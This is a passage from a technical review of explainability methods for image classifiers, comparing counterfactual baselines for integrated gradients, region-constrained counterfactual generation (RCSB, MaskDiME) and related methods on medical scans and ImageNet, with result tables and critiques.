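This is an upper bound on the error, so a nearer baseline lowers the bound but does not necessarily reduce the error. The bound can also be too high to be useful, and nobody reports $L$ for these classifiers. A ReLU network has no finite $L$ wherever its gradient jumps.

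A synthetic experiment gives better support. Geiger and colleagues inserted a tumour-shaped object into half of a set of healthy brain scans and trained a classifier to detect it, so the exact counterfactual for each altered scan is the original. As they moved the baseline step by step from the original scan, through generated approximations, to an all-black image, the attribution maps matched the inserted object less and less well.

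### Making a healthy version of the scan

Geiger and colleagues built counterfactuals with two generators that differ in whether they consult the classifier.

The first is a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks that compress an image into a short code and rebuild it. The search starts from the code for the patient's image. Gradient steps then change the code until the classifier is 99% confident that the rebuilt image is healthy, or until 50 steps have passed. Nothing in the objective keeps the image close to the original, so Geiger and colleagues rely on the starting point and early stopping for that.

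The second is a diffusion model trained on scans with their class labels. It adds enough noise to the patient's scan to hide detail but not the overall structure, then removes the noise while steering towards "healthy". To steer, it predicts the noise with and without the label and amplifies the difference between the two predictions. It does not use the classifier. A last step blends the result with the original scan, keeping strongly changed regions and moving weakly changed ones back towards the original. Since unchanged pixels get zero attribution, the blending alone probably makes the final map cleaner.

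With either generator, IG can also be averaged over 50 counterfactual baselines. The VAE produces them by sampling latent codes around the one it found, and the diffusion model by adding new randomness during denoising. The averaging comes from Expected Gradients, which averages IG over baselines drawn from the training data.

Geiger and colleagues tested how healthy these images are by measuring how far they lie, as a group, from real healthy scans in the classifier's feature space. On brain MRI, the VAE closed about 78% of the gap between diseased and healthy scans, and the diffusion model about 35%. On chest X-rays, the VAE closed only 7% and the diffusion model 17%. Per pixel, the generators changed the diseased region 1.7 to 5.4 times as much as the rest of the scan. But the diseased region is usually a small part of the scan, so much of the total change can still fall outside it.

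### Comparing the maps with doctors' annotations

The tests used 80 manometry recordings, 263 chest X-rays with a pneumothorax and 277 brain MRI scans with a tumour. Each had a mask marking the diseased region. The table gives the share of the total attribution that fell outside the mask, so lower is better.

| Map | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG, black baseline | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
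| IG, white baseline | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| IG, blurred copy as baseline | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| IG, random healthy scan as baseline | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| IG, best counterfactual baseline | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Plain difference map, better generator | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

The best counterfactual baseline outperforms the other baselines on every dataset, but by varying margins. On manometry, it moves 13 percentage points of the attribution into the diseased region. On chest X-rays, it is only 2 points better than a blurred copy of the scan, which is trivial to make, and a white baseline ties with it on another measure of overlap. The chest X-ray generators also moved the images least towards health. Even in the best maps, most of the attribution falls outside the mask of the diseased region.

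The results for the standard baselines partly match the two-pixel example. Brain tumours are bright in these scans, and black is by far the best standard baseline for them. A pneumothorax is dark, and white does slightly better than black. Manometry doesn't match the example, because black does better than white even though several of its classes consist of low pressure.

Using a random healthy scan as the baseline tests the third condition of semantic missingness separately, because the scan is real and free of disease but belongs to somebody else. It did about as well as a black image on two datasets and clearly worse on brain MRI. Averaging over 50 healthy scans helped little, so most of the counterfactual's benefit seems to come from matching the patient's own anatomy. Averaging over 50 counterfactuals of the same scan also made almost no difference, presumably because they are so similar.

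A counterfactual can also serve as an explanation without gradients, through a difference map that subtracts it from the original image. Geiger and colleagues compared this map with IG computed from the same counterfactual, and the difference map did worse in nearly every comparison. The exception was the area under the precision-recall curve on manometry, where the VAE's difference map scored 0.33 and the best IG map 0.32. That measure depends only on how the pixels rank, so a difference map can score well by placing the diseased pixels near the top, even if it spreads small values over the rest of the image. In the VAE's map, 87% of the total fell outside the mask.

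The advantage of IG follows from its formula, which multiplies each pixel's difference by the average gradient along the path. IG from a counterfactual is therefore a difference map weighted by the classifier's sensitivity. Suppose the two-pixel image had a third pixel that the classifier ignores, and the generator brightened it by 0.5. The difference map would mark it with 0.5, but IG would give it zero. Although IG can remove irrelevant changes, it cannot restore a relevant pixel that the generator failed to change, because a pixel with zero difference always gets zero attribution.

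### An ablation test that did not behave

Overlap with a doctor's mask shows whether an attribution map highlights the regions the doctor marked, but not whether it highlights the pixels the classifier relies on. Ablation tests are the usual way to check the latter. They replace pixels in order of attributed importance and record how fast the classifier's confidence falls. A steep fall is meant to indicate a good map.

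Geiger and colleagues first checked whether the ablation test favors medically meaningful maps. They took the map from the black baseline, set everything outside the doctor's mask to zero, and ran the test on the result. This map has no attribution outside the diseased region, so it should score well if the test favors medically meaningful maps. It did not score well on any of the three datasets. The results also depended on whether the replacement pixels came from the image's mean, the middle of its range or an average of healthy scans. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the classifier may use information outside the mask, or that replacing pixels may produce images so unnatural that the classifier's confidence falls for that reason alone. Their experiment cannot separate these explanations, and they decided not to use ablation tests to measure medically meaningful attribution.

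The reference map also has a weakness that they don't discuss. It is computed with a black baseline, which assigns almost no attribution to black pixels. If a lesion is dark, the map may be nearly empty once restricted to the mask, and its ranking of the pixels would then be close to arbitrary. In the two-pixel example, the restricted map would be zero everywhere. This could explain some of the failure on chest X-rays and manometry, but hardly any on brain MRI, where the tumours are bright. Restricting a counterfactual-baseline map to the mask would be a fairer check.

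Dropping the test is defensible, but it leaves the case for counterfactual baselines dependent on agreement with annotations. If a classifier relied on a hospital's label in the corner of the X-ray, an accurate map would place attribution on the label and score lower for it.

### Latent-space integrated gradients

*medXGAN*, which interpolates in latent space between the healthy and the diseased scan, has a generator that takes two codes, $z_1$ for the anatomy and $z_2$ for the disease, and setting $z_2$ to zero gives the healthy version. Dravid and colleagues compute

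$$\mathrm{LIG} = \big[G(z_1,z_2)-G(z_1,0)\big]\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(G(z_1,\alpha z_2)\big)}{\partial x}\,d\alpha$$

Images on a path through a generator's latent space look more like real scans than a blend of two photographs does. But the integrated gradients formula multiplies the average gradient by the total difference between the endpoints, which is correct only if every pixel changes at a constant rate. On a latent path, a pixel may change slowly at first and quickly later. For example, suppose $f(x)=x^2$ for a single pixel whose value is $\alpha^2$ as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. The score rises by 1, but the formula gives ⅔. Multiplying the gradient by the pixel's change at each step, then adding up the results, would restore completeness.

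Dravid and colleagues found that on brain scans their map gave a non-zero value to only about one fifth as many pixels as ordinary IG with a black baseline. This makes the map easier to read, although a sparse map can still be wrong. Their generator failed on unusual inputs such as heavily zoomed-in scans, where it recovered some of the structure but lost many details.

Geiger and colleagues report poor results for latent-space IG, with the share of attribution outside the mask at 0.80 on manometry, 0.96 on chest X-rays and 0.84 on brain MRI. They object that both endpoints are synthetic, so the method never explains the patient's actual scan. However, they tested an adaptation to their own VAE, and their formula follows a straight line in pixel space between the two generated images instead of the curved path of *medXGAN*. The comparison is informative about the effect of replacing the real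 scan with a reconstruction, because that is the main difference between the adaptation and their own VAE method. On brain MRI, this replacement raised the share outside the mask from 0.61 to 0.84.

### IG²: building the baseline and the path together

Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, do without a generator. They choose a reference image from another class and then change the original step by step, so that the classifier's internal representation of it moves towards that of the reference:

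$$\min_{\delta}\;\lVert \tilde f(x+\delta)-\tilde f(x^{r})\rVert_2^2$$

Here $x^r$ is the reference and $\tilde f$ is the activations in the network's second-to-last layer. The intermediate images form the path, and the last one is the baseline. The attribution is the sum, over all steps, of the gradient of the original class score multiplied by the corresponding search step. The method gets its name from the fact that each step is itself a gradient.

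A toy example in the IG² paper shows why the path can matter. The function is $\max(x_1,\,x_2-1)$ and the input is $(3,3)$. On the straight line from $(0,0)$, the first term is always larger, so IG assigns all the attribution to $x_1$. The IG² path ends at $(0,1)$ and assigns some of the attribution to $x_2$. A straight line from $(0,1)$ would still assign all of it to $x_1$, so in this case the difference comes from the path.

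On real images the split is less clear. Zhuo and Ge tested the baseline and the path separately on wafer maps, images that show which chips on a silicon disc are defective. Using their baseline with a straight-line path raised the share of attribution inside the annotated defect from 0.34 to 0.51, and switching to their path raised it further, to 0.55. But the path did more for the area under the softmax information curve, which rose by 0.013 with the new baseline and by another 0.056 with the path.

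IG² clearly beat the black baseline in its developers' own experiments, but did worse than black on all three datasets in tests by Geiger and colleagues. The table shows the share of attribution inside the annotated region, so higher is better. Only comparisons within a row are meaningful, because the datasets and classifiers differ and the two teams may have processed the maps differently.

| Images | Tested by | IG, black baseline | IG² |
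|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | Zhuo and Ge | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Wafer maps | Zhuo and Ge | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Faces | Zhuo and Ge | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Manometry | Geiger and colleagues | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Chest X-ray | Geiger and colleagues | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Brain MRI | Geiger and colleagues | 0.35 | 0.09 |

A likely reason is that IG² finds its baseline by taking gradient steps directly on the pixels. Zhuo and Ge acknowledge that their optimisation follows a standard adversarial attack without the usual limit on the size of the change. They expect the result to stay close to real images because its representation matches that of a real reference, but an unrealistic image can have the same representation as a realistic one. Scattered pixel changes may harm attributions more for subtle disease in a grey scan than for a large dog in a photograph.

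Settings may matter too. Zhuo and Ge found that large steps make the maps noisy and small steps make them incomplete. They also found that a reference from a closely related class gives a cleaner map that covers less of the object. They chose the step size separately for each dataset. The table shows only that the advantage of IG² doesn't carry over automatically, because nobody has yet run both methods on both groups of images with equal tuning.

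### Does a generated path help at all?

Several newer methods focus on improving the path. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution*, aim to keep the intermediate images close to the data manifold. Diffusion Integrated Gradients (DiffIG), by Kim, Lee and Choi (2026), trains a diffusion model on random paths, in which different features move from the baseline to the input at different speeds. When explaining an image, it steers towards paths with desired properties. Kim, Lee and Choi report that it matches or beats existing path methods. The baseline is not a counterfactual, so DiffIG addresses noise along the path but does not settle which baseline to use.

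Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, doubt that the diffusion model contributes much. DiffIG is evaluated on the gap between the results of adding the top-ranked pixels and deleting them, and the network that guides it is trained to predict nearly the same score. Without this guidance, DiffIG kept 96 to 99% of its best score. Averaging over more paths improved DiffIG substantially, but doesn't require a diffusion model.

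By completeness, the baseline determines the total attribution for a given image, and changing the path only redistributes that total among pixels. If the score is a sum of separate functions of each pixel, as in the two-pixel example, changing the path has no effect. Otherwise, a pixel that has the same value in the image and its counterfactual can still receive a non-zero attribution if the path changes that value and then restores it. A curved path could therefore recover some of the shared evidence to which a straight path gives zero attribution.

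Their experiments covered three sets of photographs, two classifiers and 15 attribution methods. They took baselines and paths from generative models and removed one component at a time. Straightening the paths clearly helped with a diffusion model and had mixed effects with a second generator. Giving each image another image's baseline improved the deletion score in all 12 settings. The best method overall used no generator. It averaged straight-line IG over 16 images of random noise and came first on seven of nine measures.

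The tailored baselines in these experiments were noise patterns from which a generator could rebuild the photograph, not images of the same scene with the object missing, so the apparently unfavorable results may not apply to counterfactual images. Kavak and Wachinger say that generative models may still be valuable for semantic counterfactuals. In the medical tests, a single noise image was among the worst baselines, with 82 to 94% of the attribution outside the mask. Those tests did not include the averaged noise baseline. Because it takes little compute and did well on photographs, future tests of counterfactual baselines should include it as a control.

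### Computing cost and circular reasoning

Training the generator takes most of the computing time for a counterfactual baseline. Geiger and colleagues trained each VAE in 28 to 65 minutes and each diffusion model in 11 to 41 hours on a single data-centre graphics card. After that, generating one counterfactual took at most about 2.5 seconds. Generating 50 with the VAE took hardly longer than generating one, because nearly all the time goes into finding the first code. With the diffusion model, 50 took about half a minute on two of the datasets. IG² needs no training, but it is 10 to 20 times slower than ordinary IG because it computes a new path for each reference and usually averages over about ten references.

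A more serious objection is that the reasoning may be circular. With the VAE, the classifier's gradients determine which pixels change, and the same classifier's gradients then determine how much credit each change gets. If the classifier responds to some meaningless texture and the VAE can produce it, the search will alter the texture and IG will highlight it. The counterfactual and the attribution map will agree, but that isn't independent evidence that either is right about the disease. The map may still describe the classifier accurately.

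*medXGAN* shows how far a generator can adapt to a classifier. Dravid and colleagues trained the generator with the classifier's feedback. The classifier correctly labeled 85.2% of real brain scans and 99.2% of generated ones, compared with 75.0% and 93.7% for chest X-rays. The generated scans apparently show the features the classifier uses to detect disease more clearly than patients' scans do. Geiger and colleagues' realism scores for the VAE have a similar problem, because they measured realism in the features of the same classifier that had guided the VAE. This may be why the VAE's brain scans appear so much more realistic than the diffusion model's, even though the two models give almost equally good maps.

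The diffusion model avoids this circularity because it does not use the classifier. It had the lowest share of attribution outside the mask on chest X-rays and brain MRI, so classifier guidance cannot explain the whole benefit. But the diffusion model removes what distinguishes diseased from healthy scans in its training data, and the classifier may depend on something else. If the classifier relies on a mark that the diffusion model leaves in place, the mark gets zero attribution and the map does not show the shortcut.

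Completeness makes this easy to detect. If the supposedly healthy image still has a high disease score, the map leaves most of the original score unexplained. If a scan scores 0.95 and its diffusion counterfactual scores 0.70, the map accounts for only 0.25, and the evidence for the rest lies in whatever the two images share. Printing both scores beside the map would let a doctor see this without extra computation.

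## Using an attribution map to decide where the counterfactual may change

Integrated Gradients (IG) from a counterfactual baseline separates relevant changes from irrelevant ones after a generator has made them. Another approach is to prevent most of the irrelevant changes. Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, begin with a photograph that a classifier correctly labels "jay". A leading earlier method turns it into a realistic image that the classifier labels "bulbul", another bird. The method changes the head and feathers, but it also changes the texture of the branch and the copyright caption, so nobody can tell from the image which changes mattered.

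Sobieski and colleagues therefore choose a region in advance and allow changes only there. Let $x^*$ be the original image, $y$ the target class, and $R$ a mask that is 1 inside the region and 0 outside. The counterfactual $x$ must satisfy two conditions:

$$\arg\max_c f_c(x) = y, \qquad (1-R)\odot x = (1-R)\odot x^*$$

where $f_c$ is the probability of class $c$ and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The two images are identical outside the region, so whatever changed the label must be inside it. For the jay, editing only the head changes the label to "bulbul", and so does editing only the body. Either edit is enough by itself, which nobody could have learned from the unrestricted counterfactual.

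### From the attribution map to a region

The method is called RCSB, short for Region-Constrained Counterfactual Schrödinger Bridge. A user can draw the region by hand, or a segmentation program can outline an object. The automatic version uses an attribution map:

1. Compute the IG map for the predicted class.
2. Divide the image into square cells, for example of 16 by 16 pixels, and add up the absolute attributions in each cell.
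3. Keep the highest-scoring cells until they cover a chosen share of the image, for example 5%.

An image of 256 by 256 pixels has 256 such cells, so 5% is about 13 cells. The cells are needed because IG maps are speckled. On a photograph of a squirrel, the top 5% of individual pixels were scattered, while the top cells covered the squirrel's head.

Adding up absolute values discards the sign of each attribution, so a pixel that counts against "squirrel" raises the total for its cell as much as one that counts for it. This is reasonable for choosing where to edit, since changing either kind of pixel could alter the label. However, the chosen region may include evidence against "squirrel" as well as evidence for it.

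### Repainting the region

Inpainting means filling a hole in an image so that it fits its surroundings. An ordinary diffusion model starts from pure noise, so its early images contain nothing that a classifier could recognise. RCSB uses an image-to-image Schrödinger bridge, a relative of the diffusion model that learns from pairs of masked and complete photographs to turn a masked photograph directly into a complete one. Only the hole starts as noise, so the bridge and the classifier can both use the rest of the photograph from the beginning.

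The classifier's gradient steers each step towards the target class. However, the classifier learned from clean photographs, and its gradients are unreliable when part of the image is noise. RCSB therefore computes a denoised estimate $\hat x_0$, the average of the clean images that could lie behind the current noisy one, and runs the classifier on that. The next image is

$$x_{n-1} = \mu_n\,\hat x_0 + (1-\mu_n)\Big(x_n + s\,\frac{\bar g_n}{g}\Big)$$

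where $\bar g_n$ is the classifier's gradient after smoothing over the steps, $g$ is the length of the first such gradient, and $s$ sets the strength of the steering. The weight $\mu_n$ approaches 1 as the noise disappears, so the classifier has the least influence in the final steps. Sobieski and colleagues wanted this because a strong push at the end could introduce adversarial changes.

RCSB can start the region as a mixture of the original image $x^*$ and noise $z$, $(1-\tau)x^* + \tau z$, instead of pure noise. With $\tau = 0.6$, the mixture is 40% original and 60% noise, which preserves some of the animal's structure. A lower $\tau$ preserves more of the original and leads to subtler edits.

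Sobieski and colleagues added these components one at a time on about 2,000 images of zebras and sorrels (reddish-brown horses), and measured realism with FID, where lower is better. Using the classifier without any of them gave an FID of 46.4. Adding the denoised estimate reduced it to 27.5, then smoothing the gradient reduced it to 23.1, rescaling by the first gradient to 20.2, and finally the partly noised start to 16.1.

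### Five measures and the ImageNet results

Most papers on this kind of counterfactual report the same five measures.

- **Flip rate** is the share of images for which the classifier predicts the target class after the edit.
- **FID** (Fréchet inception distance) compares two sets of images, here originals and counterfactuals. A standard network turns every image into a list of features, and FID compares the means $m$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of the two sets: $\lVert m_r-m_g\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$. Lower is better.
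- **sFID** (split FID) corrects for the fact that a counterfactual shares most of its pixels with its own original. It splits the images at random into two halves and compares counterfactuals from one half with originals from the other.
- **S³** is the cosine similarity between the original and the counterfactual in the features of a network called SimSiam. A value of 1 means that the features point in the same direction.
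- **COUT** (counterfactual transition) copies the counterfactual's pixels into the original in $M$ steps, starting with those that changed most, and records how early the prediction changes.

If $x^{(m)}$ is the image after $m$ steps and $y^*$ is the original class, then

$$\mathrm{COUT} = A_y - A_{y^*}, \qquad A_c = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=0}^{M-1}\frac{f_c(x^{(m)})+f_c(x^{(m+1)})}{2}$$

Suppose there are ten steps, and at one of them the classifier switches from complete certainty about the old class to complete certainty about the new one. COUT is 0.9 if the switch happens at the first step and −0.9 if it happens at the last.

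The main test used a ResNet-50 classifier and pairs of similar ImageNet classes. The table gives the results for turning zebras into sorrels and sorrels into zebras, the hardest pair.

| Method | Flip rate | FID | sFID | COUT | S³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 81.0% | 67.7 | 98.4 | −0.25 | 0.90 |
| LDCE | 88.0% | 84.2 | 107.2 | −0.06 | 0.78 |
| DVCE | 57.8% | 33.1 | 43.9 | −0.21 | 0.62 |
| RCSB, 10% of the image | 94.7% | 8.0 | 16.2 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
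| RCSB, 30% of the image | 99.7% | 13.0 | 20.4 | 0.70 | 0.82 |

ACE makes an unrestricted edit, then keeps only the areas that changed most. LDCE edits the image in the latent space of a diffusion model, and DVCE takes some of its gradients from a second classifier trained to resist adversarial examples. On the other two pairs (cheetah/cougar and Egyptian/Persian cat), RCSB with a 10% region changed the label of every image. Its FID was 17.2 for cheetah/cougar and 23.0 for the cats, compared with 46.9 and 46.6 for DVCE.

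Some of this advantage comes from the region constraint. Nine tenths of each counterfactual is unchanged from the original photograph, which lowers FID, a bias that Sobieski and colleagues acknowledge. sFID avoids comparing an image with its own near-copy, but the unchanged pixels still look real. COUT also favours small regions. If its steps run through all the pixels, the counterfactual is complete after the first tenth of the steps, and if the classifier then assigns the target class a probability of 1, COUT is at least 0.8.

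The flip rate has no such bias, but it depends on the classifier. RCSB reached flip rates of 84 to 100% on eight other classifiers but only 36% on a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples. Sobieski and colleagues blame settings they had not tuned for that model. Some of the flips on ordinary classifiers may also rely on subtle patterns that the resistant one doesn't respond to, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

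### Fixed masks and moving masks

*From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) also fixes the region first, but takes it from a class activation map, the type of map Grad-CAM produces. Luu, Le and colleagues point out that these maps often overlap for similar classes. For one cat, the maps for "Egyptian cat" and "Persian cat" both highlight the area around the face, while the counterfactual shows that longer, fluffier fur would change the label.

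Their method edits the image in the latent space of Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, and sets the classifier's gradient to zero outside the mask. Decoding the edited latent code can alter the background, so they adjust the decoder for each photograph to reproduce the background as closely as possible. The match is only approximate, which weakens the argument that whatever changed the label must be inside the mask. Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2024), in the first version of their paper, raise another objection to Stable Diffusion. The model was trained on 5 billion images, while an ImageNet classifier is trained on about 1 million, so the edit may contain features that are absent from the classifier's training images.

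A mask computed from the original image may also stop fitting as the image changes. When a face begins to smile, the relevant area can spread from the mouth to the cheeks. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) therefore recomputes the mask at every denoising step. It takes the gradient of the classification loss at the current clean estimate, averages its absolute value over the colour channels, and keeps the top 5 or 10% of pixels. It resets everything outside this mask to the original photograph, with the appropriate amount of noise added. A second mask, containing only the top quarter or half of those pixels, limits what may change in the clean estimate that the classifier sees next. Guo and colleagues added it because the classifier's gradient faded as the image approached the target class.

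The final image can differ from the original only inside the last of these masks. The masks cover more of the image than their percentages because a final step widens every selected spot, so an isolated pixel becomes a 5-by-5 block.

The moving mask helped on the CelebA face photographs, where the task was to add or remove a smile:

| Version | FID | COUT | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 15.94 | 0.96 | 100% |
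| Fixed mask | 4.21 | 0.70 | 99.7% |
| Moving mask, same for both images | 0.71 | 0.81 | 100% |
| Moving mask, smaller for the clean estimate | 0.71 | 0.87 | 100% |

The version without a mask has the highest COUT, although its images have visible artefacts. A high COUT therefore doesn't mean that an edit is small or free of artefacts. On the same task, RCSB had an FID of 2.98 and a flip rate of 99.8%. In a driving test, where the classifier decides whether to go forward or slow down, MaskDiME also changed the label of every street scene, but ACE had a better FID.

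MaskDiME had more difficulty on ImageNet. On zebras and sorrels, it had a higher flip rate (99.7%) and a higher COUT (0.85) than RCSB with a 10% region, but a worse FID (32.5 against 8.0). RCSB also had the better FID on the other two pairs. Guo and colleagues say that gradients are noisy when there are many classes and can put the mask in the wrong place. MaskDiME ran more than 30 times as fast as DiME, the diffusion method it extends, and used about a tenth as much GPU memory as ACE or RCSB.

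MaskDiME uses the plain gradient because IG needs dozens of passes through the network for each map. Sobieski and colleagues compared 11 attribution methods for choosing which 20% of the image to edit, using zebras and sorrels. The plain gradient had the highest flip rate at 98.4%, followed by IG at 97.4%, with Grad-CAM at 87.1% and occlusion at 86.0%. The plain gradient also had the worst FID of the 11, and they chose IG as the best compromise. The plain gradient can poorly explain why an image got its score, as the reflex camera example showed, but it is useful for editing because it marks the pixels where a small change has the most effect. A high flip rate therefore doesn't prove that the attribution map explains the original prediction well.

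With a fixed mask, a user can test a hypothesis, such as whether changing only the beak could alter the label. The search itself determines a moving mask, which can therefore suggest such a hypothesis but can't be used to test one chosen in advance.

### Swapping features and shifting pixel values

Two other methods use attribution to place an edit without a generative model. Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025), in *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability*, explain mistakes, and their counterfactual is a change that would make the classifier right. They work on the grid of features in the network's last convolutional layer. A step they call saliency partition estimates how much each grid position contributes:

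$$s_k = p(h) - p(h\odot \tilde G_k)$$

Here $h$ is the feature grid, $p$ the model's prediction score, and $\tilde G_k$ a mask close to 1 everywhere except a smooth dip around position $k$. Zhang and colleagues call $s_k$ an approximate Shapley value. A true Shapley value averages a feature's effect over all combinations of the other features, while this formula weakens one neighbourhood at a time with everything else present. If two positions carry the same evidence, weakening either one may have little effect, so both may get low values.

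The algorithm takes the position with the highest value and replaces its features with similar ones from 20 correctly classified images, choosing a replacement that also raises the probability of the correct class. It repeats this until the prediction is correct or 100 rounds have passed. Comparing the grid before and after gives two maps, one of the features that supported the wrong class and one of the features that support the correct class. In one example, the network mistook a cactus wren for a roadrunner. The first map highlights the head, and the second highlights the area around the feet.

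Zhang and colleagues tested the maps on photographs of birds and dogs by inserting pixels into a blurred image, or deleting them from the original, in order of importance. With a ResNet-50 on birds, their method had the best insertion score, 43.0 against 41.3 for the next best, but with a VGG-16 the existing method FG-CAM scored higher, 39.3 against 34.3. It is unclear whether saliency partition improves the deletion score, where lower is better, because the paper gives the full method's score as both 10.27 and 9.27, and the score without saliency partition is 10.14.

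The edited grid combines features from several photographs, and possibly no real photograph would produce it. Because the grid is not an image, the user can see where the swaps happened but has to guess what the bird would have looked like.

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, edit pixels and need no gradients. They object that a generative model explains one black box with another. For an image that the classifier calls healthy, their algorithm proceeds as follows:

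1. Find the most similar image that the classifier calls diseased.
2. Look up the pixels that explain that image's label. These are either sufficient pixels, which produce the label with the rest masked, or a larger "complete" set, whose removal also changes the label. A tool called ReX finds them beforehand by masking parts of the image and running the classifier.
3. Place a small rectangle on the healthy image, centred where the explanation lies in the diseased one.
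4. Move each pixel value in the rectangle step by step towards the nearest value in the explanation, until the label changes. If it doesn't, try a larger rectangle.

A last step smooths the outline. The algorithm involves no randomness, and a doctor can choose the location instead.

Kelly and colleagues tested the method on 560 brain MRI images and 277 photographs of skin lesions, all of which the classifiers had called negative, correctly or not. They counted an edit as a success only if it changed the label and stayed within a given distance of the original. With complete explanations, the method succeeded on 85% of the brain images and 67% of the skin images at fairly strict distance limits. A GAN, a diffusion model and a simple patch that pasted in the other image's explanation all did worse at small distances. On skin images, all three did better when larger changes were allowed, partly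 because they replaced much of the picture.

The algorithm copies the pixel values of the explanation but not their arrangement. This discards a tumour's texture and outline, leaving roughly how bright a patch must be before the classifier reports disease. Kelly and colleagues accept unrealistic edits because they want to audit the classifier, and it is useful to find out if the classifier mistakes a patch for a tumour when no doctor would. But their claim that every change comes from causal evidence is too strong, because the pixels were sufficient in another patient's scan, in their original arrangement and position. The comparison also lacks a control with the rectangle in a random place or with pixel values from healthy tissue, so it doesn't show how much the explanations contributed.

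### Would another region have worked as well?

Attribution masks can fail because the map is wrong. Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives a black lesion zero attribution, so a mask made from that map may exclude the lesion. The generator can then edit only other parts of the image to make the classifier label it healthy. If this succeeds, the doctor sees an altered patch of ordinary tissue and an unchanged lesion, and may conclude that the classifier did not use the lesion.

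Even with a good map, a successful flip shows only that new content in the region can change the label. In one of Sobieski and colleagues' examples, the classifier labels a photograph of a volcano beside the sea "volcano". They let RCSB edit only the shore, and the label became "seashore" once the water turned a lighter blue and shapes like stones appeared. This shows what the classifier associates with a seashore, but not that the label "volcano" depended on the shore.

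Suppose, with invented numbers, that the classifier's preference for "volcano" over "seashore" is $2v-3s$, where $v$ measures how volcano-like the mountain looks and $s$ how beach-like the shore looks. In the original photograph, $v=1$ and $s=0.2$, so the preference is 1.4 and the label is "volcano". Raising $s$ to 0.8 lowers the preference to −0.4 and changes the label to "seashore", even though the shore already counted against "volcano" in the original photograph.

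Sobieski and colleagues also tried ignoring the pixels with the highest attributions and building the region from the rest. In another test, they used random shapes for the region. The table shows the flip rates.

| Region | Share of image | Zebra–sorrel | Cheetah–cougar | Egyptian–Persian cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest attributions | 10% | 94.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Top half of pixels ignored | 10% | 78.5% | 93.1% | 94.6% |
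| Top 70% of pixels ignored | 10% | 79.2% | 95.7% | 94.2% |
| Highest attributions | 20% | 97.4% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Random shapes | 10–20% | 87.6% | 96.6% | 96.9% |

The map helps, since its regions flip 5 to 16 percentage points more images than regions of equal size that exclude the half of the pixels it ranks highest. Excluding those pixels lowers COUT further, from 0.74 to 0.40 on zebras and sorrels. Even so, RCSB could still change the label in more than three quarters of cases by editing regions that the map ranks low. Sobieski and colleagues present this as a sign of the method's versatility, but it is a warning for someone reading a single explanation. A flip in the highlighted region is weak evidence that the region is special if most other regions would also have produced one. Realism scores don't reveal this problem, since FID improved from 8.0 to 3.6 when the region excluded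 the top half of the pixels.

The low-attribution regions probably contained some important pixels. The procedure ignores such pixels when it scores the cells, but a chosen cell can still contain a few. The random shapes can contain them too, because they are placed without using the attribution map. In Sobieski and colleagues' examples, RCSB mostly edited the parts of a shape that overlapped features likely to matter to the classifier, and left sky and other background almost unchanged. The shapes are also often smaller than the 20% regions in the table.

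A result from Luu and colleagues helps explain why so many regions work. Let $u$ be the classifier's full gradient and $v$ the same gradient with everything outside the mask set to zero. Then $u\cdot v=\lVert v\rVert^2$, so the cosine of the angle between them is $\lVert v\rVert/\lVert u\rVert$, and the angle is below 90° unless the gradient inside the mask is exactly zero. Even if the region holds only 4% of the gradient's squared length, the angle is 78°. A small enough step within almost any region therefore moves towards the target class, though this doesn't guarantee that the label will eventually change.

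A useful control for a single image would be to repeat the edit with the same settings in about 100 random regions of the same size and shape, recording the probability of the target class each time. If editing the highlighted region flips the label and only three of the random edits do, this classifier's prediction is unusually easy to change in the highlighted region. If 90 of them do, the flip is little evidence that the map's choice of region matters. Low-attribution regions on the same object make a stricter control, since random regions often land on sky or grass, where a generator may have little usable content to edit. With RCSB, each edit takes 100 steps through a large network, so running 100 controls multiplies the computation for one explanation by about 100. Testing a sample of images would take less computation and would at least show how often the highlighted region beats the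 alternatives.

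## Deriving both explanations from a single computation

In the methods so far, one explanation comes first and the other builds on it. *Derivative-Free Diffusion Manifold-Constrained Gradient for Unified XAI* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2025) derives both from an estimated direction in which an image can change realistically while the classifier's scores change. Displaying this direction gives an attribution map, and following it step by step leads to a counterfactual. The method, FreeMCG, needs only the classifier's outputs. Goldwasser and Hooker's method, Counterfactual Attacks, needs gradients and attributes the change to named features, such as glasses or grey hair, instead of pixels.

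### Replacing the gradient with a covariance

FreeMCG estimates the direction in four steps:

1. Make $K$ copies of the image and add different random noise to each.
2. Let a diffusion model estimate the clean image behind each noisy copy. This gives $K$ neighbours $x_1,\dots,x_K$, which should differ from the original in realistic ways.
3. Run the classifier on every neighbour and record its logits $f(x_k)$, the raw scores for all the classes.
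4. Average the neighbours' differences from their mean, weighting each by how far its scores moved towards the class of interest, $c$.

As a formula, the direction is

$$v_c = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(x_k-\bar x)\,\Big[\big(f(x_k)-\bar f\big)\cdot(e_c-p)\Big]$$

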